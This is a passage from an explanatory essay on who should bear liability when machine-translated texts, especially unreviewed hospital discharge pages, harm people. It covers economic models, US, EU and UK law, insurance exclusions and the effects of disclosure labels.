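In translation, handing over control means removing the reviewer. Higher damages for injuries caused by unreviewed pages would give hospitals and developers a reason to keep the reviewer. But a discharge page can't cause the kind of disaster Chen and Hua have in mind, though a mistranslated evacuation order might come closer. In the later version of their article, in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that when a company could do research aimed specifically at its extreme risks, regulations limiting those risks may work better than liability.

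Developers may be judgment-proof too. Google and Microsoft could easily pay for the injuries that bad translations are likely to cause, but a start-up selling a hospital app might close instead. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose single-developer model appeared earlier, study developers whose losses the law caps. Such a developer keeps the profit if a risky algorithm succeeds and leaves part of the harm to others if it fails. They find that when testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome even with the cap. That combination seems to suit translation, since testing a language costs little when spread over all the pages the software will translate.

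Compulsory insurance would also ensure there was money to pay damages. Hay and Spier warn that if insurers can't tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones, they charge everyone an average premium and drive harmless buyers away, as residual liability does. But an insurer could at least ask a hospital which languages it translates into and whether anyone reviews the translated pages.

### What a court can see

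A rule that depends on who caused the harm works only if a court can find out. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies this problem for AI that acts as a doctor, focusing on what the medical record can show. If the record separates the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the illness, making the provider pay for the AI's errors works as well as liability can. If the record is too crude, the best result may be out of reach, because a payment large enough to make the provider careful would also compensate patients for injuries they brought on themselves, weakening their own reason to take care.

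When a child gets worse after leaving hospital, a saved copy of the translated page and the English original would show whether the translation was wrong. But staff who use their own phones may leave no copy. A liability rule that applied only to recorded translations would also give hospitals a reason not to record them, unless the law treated a missing record as evidence against the hospital.

Chan also points out that the developer can design the record that its own liability depends on. A translation app might, for example, add the same advice to consult a professional to every medical sentence. That would look good in court, but it wouldn't help a nurse who already knows the output may be wrong and has no interpreter available.

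Courts may also hold the person closest to the error responsible. A commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, describes a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide for failing to supervise a system that rarely needed supervision. The commentary calls the driver a "liability sponge". A nurse told to check a Somali page without being able to read it would be in a worse position, since the driver could at least see the road. In the economic models one buyer makes every decision, but in a hospital a manager decides whether to pay for reviewers and a nurse sends the page. Holding the hospital liable gives the manager a reason to pay for reviewers, while holding only the nurse liable does not.

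### Who bears the cost in the end

The most serious objection to making either party pay is that the hospital might stop translating. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the buyer's safe option never harms anyone, but a hospital's safe option is usually a page in English, which can harm a family that can't read it. In the earlier worked example, full liability led the hospital to return to English. Hospitals would have less reason to do so if they also had to pay for the harm caused by a missing translation. But a court would then have to decide what would have happened if the family had understood the page, which is harder than spotting a wrong dose.

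Developers can also withdraw. If Google became liable for medical translation errors in Tigrinya, a language that earns it little, it might well drop the language. That would protect patients from the worst mistakes, but their relatives would lose a tool they also use for school letters and bus timetables.

Another objection is that the people whom liability protects may end up paying for it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can make it much more expensive for people to insure against injury. They lose overall if the extra cost exceeds the safety benefit. Suppose strict liability prevented $5 of harm per patient but added $8 to each patient's bill or premium. Patients would be safer but $3 worse off. This worry is stronger for customers who pay for the product directly than for patients, whose hospital may spread the cost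 across everyone it treats. Spreading the cost is fairer to the few Somali-speaking families among them. In a public health service, however, the damages ultimately come from the same public money that pays for interpreters.

Geistfeld (2026) discusses what he calls the "perfection tax" in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. If a developer has to pay whenever one of its safeguards fails, it may be better off without safeguards. A translation firm, for example, might leave out a feature that compares the numbers in the original and the translation, because the feature will sometimes miss a wrong dose. Geistfeld would make the developer pay only when the product was more dangerous than consumers expected, taking into account adequate warnings about its limits. This works for a consumer who reads the warning, but when a hospital buys the software, the warning goes to the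 hospital, and the patient who relies on the translated page may never have seen it.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide liability case by case, based on what sort of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects automatic liability for AI financial advisers because a market crash hits all their clients at once and no adviser can prevent it. Translation errors are easier to reduce and to insure. One faulty update could put the same wrong word on thousands of pages, but the losses would be small compared with those from a crash.

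### When the buyer cannot check at all

De Chiara and colleagues assume that the buyer can check the software's output if it spends enough. For a clinician who reads no Somali, m is close to zero however much the hospital spends. Making the hospital liable therefore affects only whether it uses the software. In the worked example, it would use the software only when p was above 0.5. The argument for buyer liability depends on the buyer checking the output, so when it can't, the developer should be liable as long as buyers can't observe the software's accuracy.

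But a hospital can hire someone who reads both languages. If a reviewer caught 90 per cent of bad outputs at the same cost of 0.2, checking would be worthwhile for any p between 0.27 and 0.78, a far wider range than before. The buyer in the model also has to throw away any bad output it finds, whereas a translator can correct the page and let the family have it. Both points strengthen the case for making the buyer liable, as long as a reviewer is available in time.

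Sometimes no reviewer is available, as when a midwife faces an emergency at three in the morning or a forecaster has ten minutes before a tornado arrives. Making the buyer liable in those cases won't get the output checked, and the buyer may decide to say nothing. It makes more sense to hold the buying organisation responsible for what it could have done beforehand, such as choosing a better product, arranging telephone interpreters or preparing templates, and to hold the developer responsible for the accuracy of what it sells.

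The results differ again for low-stakes text, where the action would be worthwhile even without the AI's advice. De Chiara and colleagues find that buyers then act on a favourable output without checking it, whoever is liable, and that developer liability is always better when accuracy is hidden. An appointment reminder might be an example, since a family that turns up at the wrong time can usually rebook.

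The models fit poorly in two other respects. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, even the worst AI is right half of the time. But a translated passage can go wrong in many ways at once, and nearly all the machine's Somali passages in Seattle had a serious error. When software is that bad, it may be sensible to start from a professional translation, but none of these models includes that option.

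In Hay and Spier's model and in that of Obidzinski and Oytana, a liable buyer influences the developer by paying more for a safer product. But if hospital staff use a free Google app, Google loses no revenue from them when the hospital becomes liable and tells them to stop. The hospital might then buy a better product. Competition for that contract would improve the software that hospitals buy, but might do little for the app on a patient's phone.

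It is also not always clear who the developer is. Hay and Spier ask where responsibility should end when several companies supply parts of a dangerous product, citing the fertiliser, fuel and rented truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing. The same question arises with Recite Me, the website tool mentioned earlier. If a patient acts on a mistranslated sentence on a charity's website, liability could fall on Google, which built the translator, on Recite Me, which sold it as part of another product, or on the charity, which chose to offer it. Recite Me may be the best one to hold liable, because it chose the translator and could switch off the languages that the translator handles badly. It also knows that its customers include hospitals, which Google may not know.

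## What harmed people can claim under current law

Suppose a hospital gives a family discharge instructions that AI translated into Somali and nobody reviewed. The child's dose is half a tablet in the English original but two tablets in the Somali, and the parents give two. The child might recover after two more nights in hospital, costing the family a hypothetical $3,000 in bills and lost wages, or might suffer permanent kidney damage. The family could claim against the hospital, which chose the software, or against the developer. Their chances of success depend on the country and the severity of the injury.

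### Suing the hospital in the United States

Malpractice falls under state law. The family has to prove that the hospital owed the child a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable hospital would have done, that this caused the injury, and what the injury cost. The duty is easy to prove. The family's lawyer could point to the federal rules on reviewing machine translations, because courts in many states let a jury treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness. The hospital could call doctors to testify that other hospitals do the same as it did, and common practice carries a lot of weight in malpractice cases.

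Causation is harder to prove. Even if the family has kept the page and found a translator to testify, the hospital may reply that a nurse explained the right dose through an interpreter. It may also argue that the parents should have phoned when the page made no sense, which is more persuasive the worse the Somali is.

A family that wins can recover the cost of care, lost earnings, and money for pain and suffering, though many states cap the last of these. California's cap for an injured patient is $470,000 in 2026. A lawyer would probably seriously consider a case involving kidney damage, because it means years of expensive treatment. On a $3,000 claim, a lawyer who took a third would earn $1,000, which is less than the expert witnesses would cost.

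The best-known figures on language barriers come from the National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, which studied 35 claims in four states between 2005 and 2009. Nelson Hardiman, a law firm, says that the providers had not offered a professional interpreter and that five of the patients died. Urology Times' *Adequate translation services crucial; here's why* reports that one insurer paid $2.3 million in damages and settlements and $2.8 million in legal fees, or about $66,000 and $80,000 per claim. These figures are old and concern missing interpreters, not bad software.

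Newer figures cover all misunderstandings, including those between people who speak the same language. CRICO's *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025) draws on a database of about a third of American malpractice claims. Communication failures played a part in 40 per cent of cases from 2014 to 2024. Of those, 63 per cent, or about a quarter of all cases, involved a failure between clinicians and patients or families. CRICO (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the cases in this last group ended in a payment, averaging $338,000. The average is about $135,000 when the group's unpaid cases are included.

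A claim is expensive enough to get a hospital's attention, but claims are rare. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) checked the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals against malpractice claims, and estimated that only 1.5 per cent of patients injured by negligence had filed one. Families harmed by a translation error probably claim even less often, because so few learn of it.

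### Civil-rights claims over language

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies the same ban to health care. Nearly every hospital takes federal money, and the courts have long accepted that failing to serve people who speak little English can amount to national-origin discrimination. However, two Supreme Court rulings have greatly narrowed the claims that harmed people can bring under these laws.

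In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. She relied on federal regulations, issued under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, that barred recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. They can sue under Title VI itself, but only for intentional discrimination.

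A hospital that uses bad software for Somali pages rarely intends to harm Somalis. Lower courts generally accept "deliberate indifference" in place of intent, which means that an official who could have fixed a problem knew about it and did nothing. This discourages testing, because a hospital that found errors in 92 per cent of Somali passages and kept using the software would be much easier to sue than one that never ran a test.

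*Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) limits what a successful claimant can recover. A physiotherapy practice in Texas refused to provide a sign-language interpreter for Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that she could not recover damages for emotional distress. It treated accepting federal money as a kind of contract, and contract law doesn't normally compensate distress. The Court had already ruled out punitive damages in 2002 on similar reasoning.

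The family of the child with damaged kidneys could still recover medical costs through a civil-rights claim if it proved deliberate indifference, but it could recover the same costs for malpractice without proving anything about the hospital's state of mind. The civil-rights claim might have added something in the more common case, in which a parent gets an unreadable page and spends a frightening night not knowing what to do, but the child turns out to be fine, and after *Cummings* that parent gets little or nothing.

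*Sandoval* left federal agencies to enforce the regulations on discriminatory effects, and that enforcement has weakened too. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, reports that the president ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, and that the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI regulations on discriminatory effects in December 2025. That department funds police forces and courts. The health department, which provides most of hospitals' federal money, issued separate regulations. A family can complain to it, but a complaint is more likely to lead to a new hospital policy than to compensation.

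### When the buyer is a public body

States can't claim constitutional immunity from Title VI suits, because Congress requires them to waive it as a condition of receiving federal money, but the rules for negligence claims against public bodies vary widely by state.

Washington State accepts liability for negligence as if it were a private company. Texas allows suits against the state only for certain kinds of harm, such as injuries from the use of tangible property, and caps damages at $250,000 a person. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 1994, in *University of Texas Medical Branch v. York*, that the information in a patient's medical record isn't tangible property. A family given the wrong dose by a state hospital in Texas might therefore have no negligence claim, even if it had the page showing the error and a translator willing to testify.

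People can sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but not when the claim arises from misrepresentation or from an official's use of discretion. A false sentence in a translated government notice closely resembles misrepresentation, and an asylum decision is close to a textbook example of discretion. An asylum seeker whose claim fails because of a mistranslation can appeal, and may win, but can't expect damages for the months before the appeal is decided.

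A driver can sue the officer over a roadside search under a civil-rights statute of 1871. The officer is immune unless earlier rulings had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. The Kansas and Pennsylvania rulings on Google Translate help the driver a little, but trial judges' rulings rarely count as clearly established law. The driver can sue the city only if its policy or custom caused the violation, and many police departments have no policy on translation apps. Even a driver who wins may get only one dollar in nominal damages for a half-hour stop.

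People harmed by failures in public warnings have the weakest claims. Many American courts hold that a duty owed to the public as a whole, such as issuing flood warnings, isn't owed to any individual flood victim.

### Suing the developer in the United States

The family has no contract with Google or Microsoft, but the law stopped treating that as an obstacle about a century ago. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, after which even a pedestrian injured by a defective car could sue its maker.

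The child's lawyer would have to show that the software is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a physical injury. For a design defect, most courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design. An obvious alternative here is software that compares the numbers in the two texts and flags the mismatch between "half" and "two".

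Whether a translation comes from a "product" is less clear. Courts have usually reserved product liability for physical things and treated advice as a service. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the judges accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be similar.

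A family reads a translated discharge page as they would read a book, but the hospital uses the translation software much as a pilot uses a chart. Sharkey would avoid choosing between these comparisons by asking whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and would count AI as a product on that ground. She also argues that makers of components can be liable, which would matter when a start-up's hospital app relies on a larger firm's model. Her approach is probably too optimistic about how courts will treat text. It also would not help people who lose a job, are refused a visa or waste an afternoon, because product liability typically requires injury or damage to property.

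### What the terms of service do

Developers write contracts that leave the risk with their customers. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for instance, users were not to rely on output as their only source of truth or use output about a person for medical or legal decisions affecting that person. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' fees. Organisations also had to cover OpenAI's losses from claims about their use of the service.

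These terms don't bind the child, who never agreed to them, but they do bind the hospital. If the family sues the hospital, the hospital can recover almost nothing from the developer. If the family sues the developer instead, the developer may be able to make the hospital cover the cost.

The developer can also cite its terms against the family to argue that the hospital misused the product. American courts generally ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. A third of the British public service staff in Vieira's survey had used machine translation at work, mostly Google's, so a developer would have difficulty arguing that such use was unforeseeable.

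### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case testing whether an AI supplier can be liable to people who never bought its product is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, the supplier, but none of the employers that had rejected him.

American employment law forbids employers to discriminate, and it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it. Mobley, a job applicant, had alleged that Workday's tools rejected some applicants and recommended others. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

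Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, with the supplier's knowledge but not the employers'. Workday's counsel accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew. Without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable. Patients harmed by translation software face the same problem, except that in hospitals usually nobody knows about the error.

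Under the ruling, a company isn't an employer's agent just because the employer uses its spreadsheet to filter out older applicants or its email service to send the rejections. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, leaving the claim that its tools had a discriminatory effect. Individuals can bring that kind of claim under employment law, but not under Title VI since *Sandoval*.

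The strongest objection is that an agent normally acts under somebody's control, and employers can't see how the software decides. Chang replies that employers can still switch features off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract, and that the right to control matters even if nobody uses it. This reply seems fair for a large employer with its own technical staff, but a small firm that accepts the default settings has only a nominal right to control the software.

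In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Workday had disclosed that its system handled about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In June 2026 she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let applicants pursue a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in a work history.

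Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse a wider class action. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit about rejection will have been rejected. But the missing evidence is still a problem for the applicants, and the family with the Somali page would face the same problem if a nurse used her own phone.

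Mobley's theory probably won't help that family directly. Title VI and section 1557 cover programmes that receive federal money and don't mention agents. Translation software is also closer to relaying the message than to making the decision. The theory would better fit an employer that machine-translated job interviews and then had software score them.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

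The directive lists software as a product, which is one of the points disputed in American law. Its preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Products supplied free of charge in the course of business also count, so Google Translate should be covered. Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is not covered.

The family would sue the developer and would have to prove that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses, and that this injured the child. It would not have to prove carelessness. If the family makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is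 likely. The developer can't rely on its terms of service, because the directive forbids contracts that limit its liability toward the injured person. The hospital's own carelessness doesn't remove the developer's liability.

The preamble leaves one serious gap because it says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached that view in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product.

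A developer would argue that a wrong dose in Somali is the same kind of error as the newspaper's horseradish error. The family would answer that the newspaper only printed the mistake, whereas the translation software created it, and that the directive expressly covers software. The family seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on it.

The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore doesn't cover a wrongful refusal of asylum or a detention. Somebody who developed a diagnosed psychological illness in detention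 could argue that it is covered, but would have to show that the mistranslation caused it, rather than other factors in the case.

People in that position have to claim against the state. The European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone unlawfully detained a right to compensation, and requires the authorities to tell people, in a language they understand, why they are under arrest. EU law allows damages for a refused asylum claim if the breach is sufficiently serious, but a single translation error that an appeal later corrects seems unlikely to qualify.

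The directive makes an organisation that uses AI, such as a hospital, liable only if it made the software itself or substantially modified it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault against organisations that make or use AI, partly by letting courts presume the causal link. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals in the EU therefore depend on the national rules of the 27 member states.

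### The United Kingdom

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published the final version of its legal statement on AI harms after a public consultation. The statement doesn't bind any court. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects negligence to be the main route for claims where no contract applies.

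A hospital can't delegate its duty to keep its patients safe, so an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another firm's diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. There is no obvious reason why the same reasoning wouldn't cover translation software. If it does, and a mistranslation leads to a wrong dose, a trust couldn't defend itself by showing that it had bought reputable software.

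English courts have already held NHS trusts liable for communication failures. In *Rajatheepan v Barking, Havering and Redbridge NHS Trust* (2018), staff sent a newborn home without making sure that his mother, who spoke Tamil and little English, understood how to feed him. He suffered severe brain damage, and the High Court held the trust liable. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court held that a trust could be liable when a receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about the wait and he went home.

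The taskforce thinks that failing to have a person oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. It also says that a court may draw inferences against a defendant who made the facts uncertain by failing to keep records. Such an inference could decide the case for a family whose nurse used a phone and kept no copy.

The developer's liability depends on how specialised its product is. In the taskforce's view, the maker of a narrow medical tool may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for the professional to detect. An app that translates discharge pages for clinicians who can't read them closely fits this description. The maker of a general model probably owes no duty for uses it couldn't foresee. British product liability doesn't require carelessness, but it generally covers AI only inside a physical product. The Law Commission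 announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software.

Unlawful detention is a separate wrong in English law, and the claimant needn't prove any injury. But the Supreme Court held in *Lumba* (2011) that people the Home Office had detained unlawfully could receive only nominal damages if it would have detained them lawfully anyway. An official whose file contained a mistranslated statement would very likely argue that the claimant would have been lawfully detained anyway.

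### Insurance and AI exclusions

Most hospitals insure against malpractice, which weakens any incentive the claims create. If the insurer pays the $338,000, the hospital still bears its deductible, loses some staff time and may pay a higher premium later. English NHS trusts pay into a shared scheme, and each trust's contribution depends partly on its own claims record.

Some insurers now want to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury arising from generative AI, defined broadly enough to include systems that create text. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

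These forms wouldn't necessarily affect the Somali page, because general liability policies usually leave claims over treatment to a separate malpractice policy. If malpractice insurers adopted similar wording, the hospital would bear the whole cost of a claim, which would give it more reason to pay for a $24 review. But perhaps only one injury in a hundred leads to a claim, so the hospital would still pay for only a small part of the harm.

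The exclusion might matter more to the family, because a large hospital can pay $338,000 without insurance but a small clinic may not be able to. A manager who learns of the exclusion will probably also ban the software, which may only push staff back to English pages or their own phones. An insurer would do more to improve translations by covering machine-translated pages that a qualified person has signed.

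### How much of the harm returns to the buyer

If 1.5 per cent of patients injured in American hospitals claim for malpractice and 40 per cent of those claims succeed, about 0.6 per cent of injuries lead to payment. In the 35 language-barrier claims, legal fees were about 1.2 times the damages. At that ratio, hospitals and their insurers would pay roughly 1.3 per cent of the harm in total, if payments match losses.

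This estimate could be too high, because families rarely discover translation errors, or too low, because the people with the worst injuries are the most likely to sue and those injuries account for much of the total harm. Between 1 and 5 per cent seems reasonable, which is far below the 25 per cent that the hospital in the earlier example needed before it would pay for Somali reviews. The other figures below are guesses based on much less evidence. All of them leave out conscience, reputation and the cases that police lose when a judge excludes evidence.

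| Setting | Best claim against the buyer | Usual obstacle | Share of harm returned as damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | Malpractice | The family never learns of the error, or the loss is too small | 1–5% |
| NHS hospital | Negligence, including the duty it can't delegate | The family never learns of the error | 1–5% |
| Police search of an innocent driver | Civil-rights suit | Immunity, and a tiny award | Almost 0 |
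| Wrongful arrest | Civil-rights suit, or false imprisonment | Immunity in the US, nominal damages in England | Perhaps 5% |
| Refused asylum claim | Appeal, which pays nothing | Immunity | Almost 0 |
| Public sign or warning | Negligence | Small losses, or no duty to any one reader | Almost 0 |
| Job screening | Discrimination suit | Proof that the software scored the applicant | Unknown |

Job screening is the one setting where the figure could rise sharply, because thousands of applicants can share the cost of a single case. But Mobley sued only the developer, Workday. If he wins, the employers that used the software will pay nothing in that case, though they remain liable to anyone who sues them. Workday may raise its prices to cover the risk.

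## Labels that say a machine did the work

Damages make an American hospital bear perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the cost of the harm, so a legislature might want a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone suing. One of the cheapest is to require the hospital to print a line such as "A computer translated this text" at the top of the page, which warns the family before anyone takes a wrong dose. How much good this does depends on what the family can do with the warning, and on whether the hospital would pay for a review to avoid printing it.

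### Why good sellers might speak up without a law

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal how good their products are even if no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five firms sell translation software that gets 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent of sentences right, and buyers can't tell the products apart. If no firm publishes its score, buyers assume the average, 70. The firms at 90 and 80 gain by publishing a trustworthy test. Buyers can then work out that the other three average only 60, so the firm at 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 55, so the firm at 60 publishes. The worst firm has no reason to publish, but buyers can infer its score because it is the only one that hasn't.

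If this happened reliably, compulsory disclosure would change almost nothing and only the worst sellers would object to it. But whole industries object. The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a Los Angeles rule that made restaurants display their hygiene grades, and American hospitals' trade association opposed a proposal in 2000 to make hospitals report fatal and other serious errors. One of the main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, is why sellers fail to disclose voluntarily.

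### Why the argument fails for a translated page

Unravelling happens only if customers notice that a seller has kept quiet, assume the worst and buy elsewhere. Suppose one hospital pays $24 to have each Somali page reviewed and prints the translator's name on it, while another across town prints unreviewed pages with no name. A family at the second hospital has probably never seen a page from the first, so the missing name means nothing to them. They also get the page only after their child has been treated, when it is too late to choose the other hospital. The first hospital therefore pays $24 a page without gaining any patients.

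The argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Most hospitals have never tested their translations, so a hospital that ran a test and got bad results can keep quiet and be taken for one that never tested.

Unravelling is more likely between the developer and the hospital, because the hospital pays for business software and can switch. But the hospital has to understand the evidence and care about it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market where only some users can act on a truthful certificate of quality. Two firms each choose between an ordinary AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run and develop. A firm with the reliable model can pay to have it certified. Users who understand the certificate will pay for the extra reliability, while the others see only price and speed.

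Suppose, with invented figures, that the reliable model saves each user $10 in errors, costs the firm $2 more per user to run, and is slower by an amount each user would pay $1 to avoid. If a share λ of users understand the certificate, users on average value the reliable model at 10λ – 1 dollars more than the ordinary one. In the theoretical model, the firm gains from offering it only if this exceeds the extra $2, so λ must be above 30 per cent even before the firm pays for development and certification. If only 20 per cent of users understand the certificate, both firms sell the ordinary model. Yet every user would be $7 better off with the reliable one after the running cost and the delay, including those who never understood the certificate. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, when the reliable model is worth developing for society but not for either firm.

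Standard tests with easily compared results would raise λ. Liability works even if users do nothing. If the firm had to pay $2 per user for harm that the reliable model would have avoided, the reliable model would no longer cost more, and the threshold would fall from 30 to 10 per cent. A ban on the ordinary model would be worthwhile here if the two firms together spent less than $7 per user on development, though Zhang and colleagues warn that a ban is a blunt tool when many uses are low-stakes.

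They note that the buyer, the user and the person harmed are often different parties, but leave this out of the model. This separation makes the trap much harder to escape. A hospital that bears a tenth of the harm values the $10 saving at $1, which only offsets the delay, so it wouldn't pay the extra $2 even if every hospital understood the certificate perfectly.

### Hygiene grades and polluted water

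In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with their latest hygiene inspection grade, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per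 cent by 2003.

Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it. Their hygiene improved almost as much as that of restaurants that had to display theirs. That fits the unravelling argument, although Jin and Leslie point out that these restaurants may have expected the rule to reach them soon.

Later evidence undermined Jin and Leslie's most striking result, a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the cards arrived. Illness fell as the outbreak passed. Applying the same method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading,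 produced an equal "effect". This also weakens the finding about hygiene, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to show that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more generous. The effect on revenue doesn't depend on the hospital figures, so customers probably did respond to the cards.

Diners see the card before they sit down, pay for their own meal and can go to another restaurant, but patients can do none of these things with a translation. Published pollution records are a closer comparison, because the people who breathe the air or drink the water often can't go elsewhere either.

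Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Factories estimate their own releases, so some of the reported cuts may not have been real.

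Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. A federal law made suppliers report any breaches of drinking water standards to their customers each year, but only the larger suppliers had to post the report to every household. As a result, the larger suppliers cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

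Households can't change their water supplier without moving house, so the threat of losing customers can't explain this. Embarrassment or fear of angry residents probably does. That is encouraging for translation, but the water reports contained laboratory results, while a "machine translated" label gives only the method. A hospital's equivalent of the water reports would be a yearly report of how its translations scored in each language, sent to patients and local newspapers.

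### What the family and the hospital can do with a label

A parent who sees that a computer translated the page might ring the hospital, ask a bilingual cousin, or show the page to a pharmacist before giving the medicine. Families with the fewest people to ask are the least able to check the translation, and they also depend on it most.

A label can also embarrass the buyer, but only if people outside the family see it. If a health department had to put "machine translated, not checked" above its vaccine advice, it would invite reporters to look for mistakes. Virginia's health department changed its wording after one newspaper story. A label on a discharge page doesn't embarrass the buyer, because the patient takes the page home and only the family sees it.

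The hospital can also use the label in its defense. If the parents followed the page despite its warning, the hospital's lawyer will argue that they accepted the risk or should have checked. American courts are generally unwilling to let a hospital use a form to escape liability for its own negligence, but a jury might still put part of the blame on the parents, which would reduce the damages.

A warning label makes matters worse if it leads the hospital to stop paying for reviews. In the earlier example, reviewing a Somali passage cost $10 and prevented $39.50 of harm, so a hospital would buy the review only if it bore more than about 25 per cent of the harm. Suppose a hospital bears 30 per cent and buys reviews. If it could print a warning instead and expect to bear only 20 per cent, a $10 review would save it only $7.90, so it would stop buying them. The harm per passage would then rise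 from $6.50 to $46. Warned families would have to avoid nearly two-thirds of that harm for the change to leave people no worse off overall, even after counting the $10 saved on the review. Parents who can't read the English original seem very unlikely to manage that.

### How readers react to AI labels

Experiments suggest that AI labels make people like a text slightly less but often don't change what they do. Most of these experiments used text that AI wrote rather than translated.

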